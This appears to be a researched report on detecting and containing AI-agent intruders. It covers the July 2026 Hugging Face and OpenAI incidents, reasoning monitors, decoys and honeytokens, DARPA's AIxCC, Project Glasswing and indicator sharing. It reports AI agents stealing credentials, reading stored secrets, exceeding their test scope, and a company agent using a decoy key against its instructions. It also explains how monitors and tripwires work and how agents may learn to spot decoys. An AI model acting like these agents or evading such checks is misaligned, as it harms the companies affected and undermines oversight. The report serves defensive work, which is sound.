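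An AI intruder produces a lot of text, which is an unusual source of error for investigators. According to the SANS Institute, the evidence at Hugging Face was full of the agents' monologues and the benchmark code that resembled rootkits. What an agent writes about its own actions is sometimes false, even when it isn't trying to mislead anyone. An AI investigator that accepts the text as true could report an attack that never happened or miss a real one.

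Anthropic's monitoring tests, described earlier, suggest that this is a practical danger, since one monitor flagged far more of an agent's actions after researchers removed the agent's written reasoning. A SOC could similarly have its model classify commands and network connections without the intruder's comments, then consult the comments for clues about the intruder's goal.

Errors matter more once the AI can act on its conclusions. In the defended tests, one AI defender sometimes reported attacks that had not happened, and another locked itself out of its own machine. An analyst can discard a false report, but an AI system with permission to shut down servers would cause an outage by acting on it. The evidence so far supports letting AI gather records, propose a timeline and take minor, reversible steps. There is much weaker evidence for letting AI close serious alerts or shut down important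 systems on its own.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

After the July incident, OpenAI changed how it responds when its monitors flag an agent. The system that reads agents' written reasoning now notifies security and research staff, and OpenAI's goal is for this to happen within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building software that would end a test if nobody answers the page.

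The important change is that an unresolved severe alert should now stop the tests by default. Previously, they continued until somebody decided to stop them. The new rule would probably have helped on 19 July. If responders had been paged at the moment of the alert, they would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

It might not have helped with the port sweep of 27 June. After tracing the sweep to an approved test, the responders might have called the alert a false positive and closed it well within 30 minutes. To avoid that mistake, they would have to identify the test and also show that the agents had stayed within their permitted limits.

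OpenAI is also defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Defining who may approve a restart addresses the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

#### What an ordinary company could copy

Most companies could copy the paging and the written list of who may decide what. These cost little compared with new security software, although an employee or contractor has to be available at night. Companies should measure response time from when the software raises the alert. Measuring from when an analyst opens it leaves out the time spent in the queue, which may be the longest delay and would remain unfixed.

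The 30-minute default is harder to apply to every system in a company. Pausing a test takes some research time from OpenAI, but pausing a payment system stops sales. A company could apply the default to laptops, ordinary user accounts and its own AI agents, and prepare a less disruptive response for systems that customers depend on. Suppose it gets four severe alerts a week about laptops and user accounts, all false, and each takes 45 minutes to disprove. Each pause would last the remaining 15 minutes, or one hour a week in total.

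Such a rule could have stopped the intruder of 10 May 2026. If the intruder's search for credentials had paged the responders at 18:24, the rule would have required them to isolate the server and revoke the stolen cloud keys by 18:54, about half an hour before the intruder first used the keys. A 30-minute rule would have been too slow if the first alert had come from the gateway, where the last stage took 113 seconds.

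An ordinary company may be able to monitor its own agents' reasoning if the software records it, but not the reasoning of an outsider's agents. It also needs to know which agents it has. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind the incident, but on 29 July they found another, lightly used version. The post-mortem that the SANS Institute describes recommends giving each agent a named human owner and deciding in advance who may shut it down.

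OpenAI has not published results from the new rules, such as how often staff pause an experiment and how often the alert turns out to be false. If pauses are frequent and mostly unnecessary, staff may start closing alerts too readily to keep their experiments running.

### Is any process that waits for a person too slow?

Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* argues that the outcome still depends on security fundamentals, including a small attack surface, strict control of accounts, systems designed to contain an intruder, and a rehearsed response. Discussing the same intrusion, SANS Internet Storm Center agrees that AI's involvement does not change the remedy. It also recommends monitoring for program accounts that behave like a very fast, tireless human.

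Rapid7, which sells detection and response services, thinks manual detection workflows are obsolete. It argues that human attackers pause between exploring a network, exploiting a flaw and moving on, which gives defenders time to step in, but that agents run these stages in one continuous loop. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed* recommends that companies use AI to find their own weaknesses at machine speed, before attackers do.

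The published timelines only partly support Rapid7's description. At Hugging Face, more than eleven hours passed between the first exposure of a server's credentials and the agents' first command on one of its servers. The agents took another six and a half hours to become administrators of several clusters. The 10 May intruder was inactive for 48 minutes mid-attack. Agents may not need rest, but they still need time to find a way through an unfamiliar network, and a person who received a clear alert could have used that time to respond.

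Sophos overstates the case in the other direction when it calls the incident early evidence that traditional security disciplines work against machine adversaries. The incident shows more clearly what happens when those disciplines are missing. Permission rules did stop some of the agents' actions, but Hugging Face had also given one credential control of several clusters and failed to page its staff.

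The two sides' practical advice is more similar than their slogans suggest. According to SC Media's article, the flaws that mattered were in ordinary isolation and data-processing code. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that basic hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents, but it recommends treating every agent as a privileged insider with firm limits, which is a form of least privilege (giving each account only the access it needs). OpenAI writes that these fundamentals remain "as vital as ever" but that no single control is fully reliable, so an intruder should have to defeat several independent ones.

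Segmentation, which divides a network into parts that an intruder cannot easily cross, and least privilege both slow an intruder down. Automatic containment speeds up the defenders' response. A person has time to make a decision if the intruder needs an hour longer than the defenders do, but not if one stolen credential gives access to everything. Hugging Face makes a related point in its timeline: "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

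The case for automation is therefore strongest for the first, reversible action, such as isolating a laptop or revoking one program's token, and weakest for deciding how far the intruder got, whether to replace every credential, and when to reconnect a rebuilt system. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after less than two days of repairs, and the agents were back on the internet within a day. In that case, giving people more time to compare what they knew would have helped far more than responding faster.

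## Do decoys catch AI intruders?

Decoys can cheaply supply alerts that responders trust and can therefore act on faster. A decoy is a fake system, file or credential with no legitimate use. Security staff usually call a fake machine or service a honeypot, and a planted password, key or document a canary or honeytoken. Mittelsteadt and colleagues trace the idea to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They also describe a more recent case at the software company Grafana Labs, where an attacker stole cloud credentials that included a canary, which raised an alert as soon as the attacker tried to check it.

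### Why a single contact is strong evidence

Nobody has a good reason to log in with a password that belongs to no one, so a decoy avoids most of the false positives that ordinary rules produce. Suppose intruders get into a company twice a year. An ordinary rule detects both of them, but harmless activity also sets it off 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year. A decoy detects only one of the two, because the other never touches it, and an employee stumbles on it once every two years. These numbers are invented, but they show the difference:

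chance that an ordinary alert is real = 2 / (2 + 7,300) ≈ 0.03%

chance that a decoy alert is real = 1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 67%

The decoy misses half the intrusions, but its alerts are more than 2,000 times as likely to be real as ordinary alerts. In the earlier payment system example, an immediate shutdown made sense against a fast intruder if the chance of a real attack exceeded 17%, and only the decoy's alert would justify that shutdown.

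The calculation assumes that harmless contact is rare and that each contact is evidence of an intruder. On the open internet, automated scanners try every machine they can find. Reworr and Volkov's *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) reports 8,130,731 attempts on public decoy servers in about three months, or roughly 90,000 a day. Another attempt on a server like that gives a company almost no information about whether anyone is inside its network. The claim by Mittelsteadt and colleagues that honeypots produce "near-zero false positives" is therefore most useful for decoys placed inside the network.

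### Are agents easier to catch than people?

An intruder in an unfamiliar network has to explore it, and an AI agent can explore a great deal with little effort. Suppose a company stores 20 credentials together, two of them decoys. An intruder who tries five at random has a 45% chance of hitting at least one decoy, and one who tries 15 has a 95% chance. The agents at Hugging Face collected credentials wherever they found them, which is the kind of behaviour that sets off decoys.

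The SANS Institute commentary on that intrusion recommends using decoys liberally, because agents "cannot easily tell valid credentials or systems from honeypots". It adds that the agents' reconnaissance produced a series of signals, each too weak to escalate. Contact with a fake credential would have been a much stronger signal.

However, capable models may learn to recognize decoys. Tracebit, which sells decoys, calls attacking agents an "existential threat" to its business because a model can weigh far more information than a person when judging whether something is real. It therefore now tests its products against AI models.

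### What happened when researchers planted bait

In the tests below, the researchers launched the agents themselves, so they did not have to guess whether an attacker was an AI.

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from Horizon3.ai, summarises the largest comparison between models and people, a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that used snapshots of computer systems rather than a live attack. The study showed 21 models 174 snapshots, such as file listings and server logs, and asked which lines were worth attacking. The models chose the planted traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human professionals in an earlier study. Even when a model's written reasoning had identified a trap, the model chose to attack it about 73% of the time.

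Some of this gap may arise because the models marked lines more freely than the people did. The models also found 77.6% of the real weaknesses, against 44% for the people, and a model that marked nearly everything interesting would score high on both measures. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered a single prompt, with no tools or memory. An agent in a real intrusion might choose differently.

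Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* describes 951 live attack runs in which ten models started with limited access to a cloud account on a cyber range and tried to become its administrator. Those that succeeded took 14 minutes on average. The reported detection rate of 95.9% covers only the runs in which the agent compromised the account (Brucato, 2026, *Webinar*). In those runs, a canary alert came a median of eight minutes before the agent's first critical action. This is strong evidence that agents touch decoys early in that environment, although Tracebit designed both the decoys and the test.

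Tracebit also found that telling a model about possible decoys sharply reduced how often it fully compromised the account. But in the Horizon3.ai study, models that suspected a trap usually attacked it anyway. hrbrmstr notes this conflict, and it is still unclear whether differences in the environment, the prompts or the decoys explain it.

#### Separating the decoy from the repair

A company that installs decoys often fixes other weaknesses at the same time, so it may credit the decoys with protection that came from the repairs. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested the two separately. The target was a mock records service with a page that leaked a working key. An agent powered by a small language model tried to export the records 20 times under each of three conditions:

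| Condition | Successful exports | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| The page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page is gone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page offers a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak accounted for all the prevention Ghifiardi could measure. The decoy added detection, which removing the leak could not provide. With only 20 attempts per condition, the agent's true success rate against either defence could be as high as about 16%. Ghifiardi also told the agent where to look, so the trial did not test whether an agent would find the decoy by itself.

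In an earlier run, a different small model ignored the decoys beside the leak, took the real key and exported the records in about a minute. Ghifiardi ran this test only once with each of two decoy set-ups, so it is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way. But it shows that an intruder with a working route to its target may have no reason to touch anything else.

### When the company's own agent takes the bait

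Ghifiardi also placed a legitimate AI agent on the network. It had the correct key in its instructions, but in one trial it found the decoy key, used it instead and lost its access. People rarely make this mistake, since an employee with a working password has little reason to try another.

If a company's own agents touched the decoy from the earlier calculation once a month, they would add 12 false alerts a year, and the chance that an alert was real would fall from 67% to about 7%. A 7% chance would still justify isolating the clerk's laptop, but not shutting down the payment system.

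Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys outside the permitted scope of every company agent, so that any agent that touches one has gone beyond its task. By that standard, the alert about Ghifiardi's agent was correct even though there was no intruder. The responder still has to find out whether the alert came from an intruder or from a company agent that exceeded its task, so Ghifiardi recommends a narrow, reversible response, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes.

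### From alert to containment

A canary raises an alert but doesn't contain the intruder. Tracebit's median warning of eight minutes would be enough for the automatic containment in the earlier example, which took one minute, but not for the night shift, which took 65 minutes. A decoy alert could also go unread over a weekend, as the alert at Hugging Face apparently did.

In the intrusion of 10 May 2026, a single decoy among the stored secrets could have raised an alert no matter which of the intruder's eleven addresses the request came from. But the intruder finished copying the database about six minutes after entering the cloud account, so only an automatic response would have had a realistic chance of stopping the copying.

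Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports that no agent in its tests with canaries completed an attack path without triggering a canary, but says that spotting an attack "isn't the same as stopping it". Tracebit's later *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) supports that caveat. Seven models attacked a cloud account protected by standard canaries and reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. One of the study's charts labels these runs as having no deception, so it is easy to overlook that canaries were present and failed to stop the agents.

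Tracebit then added nine kinds of lure meant to waste the agents' time or steer them away from real targets. With all nine in place, the agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs. Four of the models failed in all 40 of their runs, while OpenAI's Astra succeeded in eight of ten. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive, so a company should not count on the average result against the best attackers. One lure used alone delayed GLM's first success from four minutes to 31 on average, but GLM still succeeded in every run.

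A decoy can contain an intruder more directly if it triggers an automatic response. In a cloud test, Ghifiardi used a decoy's alert to block the attacking client, which lost its access within about 0.3 seconds even though it held a valid key. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests afterwards. The test used a single small set-up, and the speed depended on the defender reliably identifying the client. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes luring attackers into an isolated copy of the system instead.

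AI developers are also adopting decoys for their own agents. After the July incident, OpenAI said it was adding "deception-based tripwires" to the monitoring of its research systems. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (December 2026) describes combining planted tokens with controls on the running model to stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their test environments. An ordinary company could do this with agents it runs itself, but it can't put such controls on an outsider's model.

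These responses begin only if the intruder touches the decoy. An intruder who has stolen the password for a payroll database, and wants only that database, may never touch one. Nearby decoys may not distract an agent from the real target either. In the Horizon3.ai study, traps made people 22% less likely to attack real weaknesses but had no reliable effect on the models, which often chose both the traps and the real weaknesses.

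### Using decoys to study AI intruders

A company can respond to a decoy alert without knowing whether the intruder is an AI, but researchers who want to count AI intruders must distinguish them from other intruders, which is much harder. Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research tried to do this with public servers that they had deliberately made vulnerable.

The researchers placed instructions in the text that the decoy servers displayed. Conventional attack software ignores such instructions, but a language model may follow them. A person might follow them too, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the text and type an answer. Most conventional attack software was just as fast, so response times could only rule out people.

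Of the 8,130,731 attempts, Reworr and Volkov classed eight as potential AI agents because they followed the instructions. One of the two sessions they describe in detail often had gaps of more than ten seconds, and they think a person was probably responsible. They did not measure an error rate, and wrongly flagging even one attempt in a million would produce about eight false detections. The method would also miss any agent that did not follow the instructions, so the true number could be higher or lower than eight.

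Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 the project had recorded more than 21 million attempts and 14 potential agents, three of which had passed both tests. They conclude that autonomous hacking agents existed but were not yet a significant force. The evidence that they were not yet significant is weak, because public servers of little value mostly attract opportunistic scanning, and an agent sent to attack a particular company would have no reason to visit them.

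#### The IAPS proposal

In their May 2026 report for IAPS, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose building many more honeypots designed for AI agents. They emphasize gathering intelligence more than detecting attacks. Most knowledge of what agents can do comes from tests before a model's release, which cannot show how many attackers use agents, which models they choose or what they are after. A honeypot could record an agent's commands and priorities during a real attack. Pauses at important decisions might also suggest that a person was directing the agent. Sysdig's detailed record of JADEPUFFER shows how useful honeypots could be, if the Langflow server was a decoy.

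The proposal asks governments and philanthropists to pay for research, because individual companies have little incentive to do so. It also asks existing honeypot operators to start recording signs of AI agents, even if their first estimates are rough. Governments could buy early products to encourage security companies to develop them. The estimated costs vary enormously:

| Decoy | Setup | Annual cost |
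|---|---|---|
| Canary credentials and files | About $50 | About $1,200 |
| Thinkst Canary, a ready-made fake device | About $600 | $4,000–5,000 |
| Palisade's honeypot for AI agents | About $8,000 | About $2,000 |
| A self-built honeypot with a full operating system | $67,000–115,000 | $61,000–120,000 |
| MadPot, Amazon's network of tens of thousands of sensors | $5–15 million a year | $11–30 million |

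A company that only wants to catch intruders can start with the first row. The expensive systems reveal more about an attacker's methods because they let it work for longer, but that extra detail matters mainly to researchers, governments and large cloud providers. If one of these honeypots is poorly isolated, an intruder could also use it to reach real systems.

Decoys remain uncommon despite their low price. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, writes that he has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require them, and he doubts that AI will make them mainstream. He suggests adding them to the work security teams already do on accounts, stored secrets and AI agents. For a small company, planted credentials would probably cost much less than having someone available at night to answer the alerts they trigger.

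## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show about defence?

Decoys and automatic containment help only after an intruder has got in, but repairing software flaws can keep it out. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help.

The systems in the contest examined source code. They faced no intruder, company network or stream of alerts, so the results are evidence about prevention, not about intrusion detection, containment or live defenders.

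### How the contest worked

Each team built a "cyber reasoning system", a program that had to find a flaw, prove it was real and write a patch (a code change to fix it). Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, notes that the rules strictly prohibited human interaction. Teams could prepare for months, but had to leave their systems alone once a round began.

The most detailed account is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), a group that includes both organisers and competitors. In the final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours on 48 scored challenges, built from 24 real projects such as the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most of these by hand, basing them on past flaws, so that the answers would not be in a language model's training data. In 16 challenges a flaw could be anywhere in the program, and in the other 32 the system had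 to examine a recent change. Some challenges contained no planted flaw, so only a flaw already in the original software could score there. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

Suppose a program crashes when it opens a picture file that gives a false size for the image. A system would first submit a file that causes the crash. It would then write a patch, rebuild the program, check that the file no longer crashed it and run the project's own tests. The organisers awarded the most points for work that would save a developer the most time:

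| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is right | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking the findings about one flaw | Up to 7, or as low as −7 if a link is wrong |

Most submissions lost value with time, down to half their points at the deadline. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues give fit a multiplier of

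1 − (1 − *r*)^4

where *r* is the share of a team's submissions on a challenge that were accurate. A system that was wrong half the time kept about 94% of its points. The volunteers who maintain open-source software, and have to check every patch they receive, would probably be less forgiving.

### The August 2025 final

The final results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and the semifinal counts come from DARPA (2024).

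| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Share of the found flaws that were patched | 68% | 80% |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The final's 68% is the share of all the planted flaws, although DARPA at one point describes it as a share of the flaws the systems identified. The third row, calculated from DARPA's counts, shows that most of the improvement in patching came from finding more flaws to patch. The comparison is rough, because the organisers changed the challenges and the rules between rounds. The totals also combine all seven systems, and a company running only one would have found fewer flaws.

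Six of the 18 real flaws were in C programs and 12 were in Java programs. CyberScoop reports that the systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. They do not explain why their counts are higher, but reviewers may have confirmed more findings after the award ceremony.

Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. DARPA compares this cost with bug bounties, which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison understates the systems' cost, because a task did not necessarily produce a repaired flaw and the $152 excludes the two years that teams spent building their software.

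Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits won $3 million with 219.4, and Theori, a US and South Korean team, won $1.5 million with 210.7.

### Crashes and wrong patches

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin mainly because its system kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring. Zhang and colleagues suspect the Wireshark challenge was the cause, because it needed about a terabyte of disk space and could crash a system that managed its storage badly. Another team's system, Lacrosse, ran out of memory and produced little except more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proving flaws but lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission software.

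Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler tools on the same 63 flaws. Fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail, found 34 of them. They conclude that a system that reliably combined fuzzing with a basic patching agent could have finished in the top three. The language models helped most where an input had to follow a complicated format, or where the system could focus on a recent code change.

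The wrong patches are a more serious problem for defenders. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* explains that software can rebuild a program and run tests to check whether a patch is plausible, but cannot fully verify that it is correct. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general patching agents. Experts reviewed every patch that passed the automatic checks and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent (46%). Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits had lower error rates in the contest, at 16% and 21%.

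Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. For example, an agent might limit how many times a loop could run when the fault was that the loop never ended. Others repaired only the route the test input had taken, so an attacker might reach the same flaw another way after the company had recorded it as fixed. A third group removed the flaw but damaged the program. One of these patches made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and the project's tests did not detect the error.

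### Contests with an opponent

AIxCC used real software but had no opponents. In the final of DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, automated systems spent eleven hours looking for flaws and exploiting them against their rivals while repairing their own software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper by the team that won AIxCC, describes the 2016 event as a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture with simplified programs.

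Neither contest resembled an intrusion into a company, where the attacker may have a valid password and so need no software flaw. DARPA's CASTLE programme is closer to that problem, since it trains AI agents to defend simulated networks against persistent intruders. The defended cyber ranges described earlier are closer still. For future contests, Zhang and colleagues suggest letting systems attack one another's patches, which would expose repairs that merely hide a crash.

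### What became of the systems

All seven teams released their code, and DARPA and its partner agency set aside another $1.4 million to help teams build the technology into critical software. But Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that, more than six months after the contest, the systems were largely unusable outside the teams that built them. The systems depended on a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines and could not examine a new project without that environment. Three other teams had released versions that could run on a single machine.

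Chin and colleagues, several of whom belonged to Team Atlanta, built a common framework and moved the winning system to it. The system then found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe, in eight open-source projects. This shows that the techniques work outside the contest, though newer models were by then finding bugs on a much larger scale.

### Project Glasswing

From early 2026, news about automated flaw-finding was mainly about general-purpose models rather than the contest's specialised systems. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. In May, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) described a system of more than 100 AI agents that helped its researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows, four of them critical.

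The largest effort is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) launched on 7 April with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 organisations would join the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

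According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic says the project uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That is more than the 93,450 flaws added to CVE, the main public catalogue, in 2026 up to early November. Both figures can be right, because companies often fix their own software without publishing anything. But Anthropic's count rests on a survey of some of its partners, and outsiders cannot check it.

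Outsiders can examine Anthropic's separate work on open-source software, which Anthropic (2026) tracks on a public dashboard. On 2 November it showed these totals:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

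Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the reports were recent, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had already acknowledged in May that people could not verify, report and repair flaws as quickly as AI found them. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies using Anthropic's tools on their own code were faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they did not have to wait for outside volunteers.

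The 94% confirmation rate should also be read with caution. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. The rate excludes the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

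VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, goes further and calls the project's results underwhelming. It counts only 217 fixes because it uses Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which shows fewer than the dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, accepts part of the criticism but argues that some of it misreads Anthropic's figures, and notes that the ledger omits fixes partners make to their own products. Even by the dashboard's count, most reported flaws remain unpatched.

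VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the rest are of little use to them. VulnCheck may be right, but successful patching would also keep the number low, since attackers have less reason to use a flaw that people have already patched.

Glasswing's wider programme may help responders more directly. In October, Anthropic expanded access for vetted security teams, including a level for incident response and malware analysis. Hugging Face's responders could not get this kind of help from commercial models in July.

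### From a released patch to a closed entry point

A patch protects a company only after the company installs it. In discussing its own total, Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. AIxCC measured the time to write a patch, so its 45-minute average leaves out review by the maintainers, release of a new version, and each company's own testing and installation.

Researchers usually keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch becomes available, to give users time to update. But attackers can use the patch to find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic found Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working attacks in hours instead of weeks. Anthropic tested this on flaws in Firefox and Windows, so the result shows what attackers could do with such a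 model, not how fast they act now.

The exposure of an unpatched machine can be written as

days exposed = days until installation − days until attackers can exploit the flaw

when the result is positive. In the 2024 GeoServer intrusion described earlier, attackers were exploiting the flaw by day 11 after its disclosure, and the second server was still unpatched when they entered it on day 24. It was therefore exposed for at least 13 days. If attackers had needed only six hours to prepare, it would have been exposed for almost the whole 24. Writing the patch faster would not have helped, because the delay was in installing it.

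Quick patching could also have stopped the intruder of 10 May 2026 from getting in through the known flaw it used. It would have done much less against the configuration mistakes and stolen credentials at Hugging Face. A patch also does not remove an intruder that is already inside or cancel any keys the intruder has copied.

Anthropic advises companies to shorten the time they spend testing and installing patches. Moving too quickly is also risky, because AIxCC's better systems produced a wrong patch about one time in five or six, and a faulty update can interrupt the business. A company can limit both risks by updating internet-facing servers first and testing for longer on the rest. Where no safe patch exists yet, it can restrict access to the program. On 10 May, for example, requiring a connection through the company's private network would have kept outsiders from reaching the notebook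 server.

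## Should defenders share indicators specific to AI agents?

Companies have long protected one another by sharing the traces that human intruders leave behind. Some researchers now want them to collect and share traces specific to AI agents.

### How companies share warnings now

The simplest thing to share is an indicator of compromise, such as an internet address, a domain name, a file's fingerprint or an account name. A company that receives one can load it into its SIEM and EDR software, which searches new activity and stored logs for a match. Companies also share descriptions of how an intruder behaves, often using the technique names in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. A description takes more work to use, because somebody has to turn it into a detection rule that suits the company's network.

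Much of this sharing goes through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), each of which serves one industry. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that the finance ISAC has members in more than seventy countries. North American electric utilities go further with a programme called CRISP, which covers about 70% of the region's electricity market. A device on each participating utility's network sends traffic records to central analysts in near real time. Governments and security companies also publish alerts that anyone can read. In January 2025, CISA (2025) issued a playbook for voluntary sharing of information about incidents and flaws in AI systems, which sets out the legal protections for companies that share and what the agency does with the information.

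Small companies benefit least. Joining an exchange takes staff and expertise, and the data often arrives in large volumes with little explanation.

### Why addresses go stale before habits do

Security specialists use a ranking called the Pyramid of Pain, which orders the signs of an attack by how hard they are for the attacker to change. File fingerprints and server addresses are at the bottom. A fingerprint is a number calculated from a file's contents, so changing one character produces a different fingerprint, and an attacker can rent a new server with a new address in minutes. Tactics and techniques are at the top because changing a whole method of attack is much harder.

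The time for which an indicator can block anything is roughly

useful time = time until the attacker changes it − time to share and install it

PROMPTFLUX, the malware described earlier, contains an instruction to rewrite its code every hour. Amazon's MadPot decoy network can turn a newly identified threat into protective rules within 30 minutes. Even at that speed, a fingerprint of PROMPTFLUX would be useful for half an hour at most. A company that loads new indicators once a day would usually get no protection from it. An old indicator is still useful for searching stored logs for an intrusion that nobody noticed at the time.

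File fingerprints were already becoming less useful before AI agents arrived. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's figure that 79% of the attacks the company detected in 2025 involved no malware, and so left no malicious file to fingerprint.

The longest-lasting indicators tend to be the least specific to AI. Attackers find it hard to change behaviour that an attack depends on, such as reading a stolen key before using it, which is why Elastic recommends rules about outcomes. But human intruders also have to read the key, so a rule that detects this reveals an intrusion without showing that an agent is responsible.

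### Which traces point to an agent?

Researchers and companies have suggested several kinds of agent-specific indicator. The evidence for them varies a lot.

| Possible indicator | Who can see it | Does it separate agents from people or scripts? |
|---|---|---|
| Account and usage records | The model's provider | Yes, for the provider's own model, but they may not show who is directing it |
| A program that contacts a language model while it runs | The victim | It separates some AI malware from older malware, but legitimate programs do this too |
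| Explanatory comments and plain-language labels | The victim, or anyone who obtains the files | Probably helpful, but nobody has published an error rate |
| Very fast replies | The victim or a decoy's operator | They can rule out a person typing, but not a script |
| Repetition and odd retries | The victim | Conjecture, because nobody has compared them with human intrusions |
| Places where the intruder stores tools and stolen data | The storage service, and sometimes the public | No, because human intruders use them as well |

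The AI provider has the best evidence because it knows which commands its model wrote. The name of the account the attacker used is of little use to a victim because it never appears in the victim's logs. Another AI provider could use it to check whether the same customer has signed up there. But the account may belong to an innocent customer whose key the attacker stole, as in the hacktivist case described earlier.

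Timing can be an unreliable sign of an AI intruder. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign mostly kept office hours and took weekends off. People still had to start and approve the agents' work, so a rule that looked for activity at all hours would have missed the group.

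Combining weak signs may work better than relying on one. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Volexity, a security company, concluded in October 2025 that a group it calls UTA0388 was using language models. Volexity wrote that no single piece of data could settle the question, so it relied on the campaign's pace, its variety and several decisions that made no sense. Its analysts reached this judgement after studying the group, and it would be difficult to turn into a rule that another company could install.

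Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider an agent's choice of tools a more promising indicator, because only a few tools may suit a given attack and the victim's network limits the choice further. They cite research in which patterns of tool use helped identify agents from their network traffic. They also acknowledge that most methods of telling agents from people have not been tested against advanced agents that try to avoid detection.

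### What the agents left in public in July 2026

The largest published collection of an AI intruder's own files comes from the intrusion at Hugging Face. The agents stored their tools and stolen data in public repositories on Hugging Face's platform, and HiddenLayer, an AI security company, copied what it could from two of those repositories. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) reports that the company catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510. The summary page for its longer paper, *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, also reports 510 retrieved, but out of 547.

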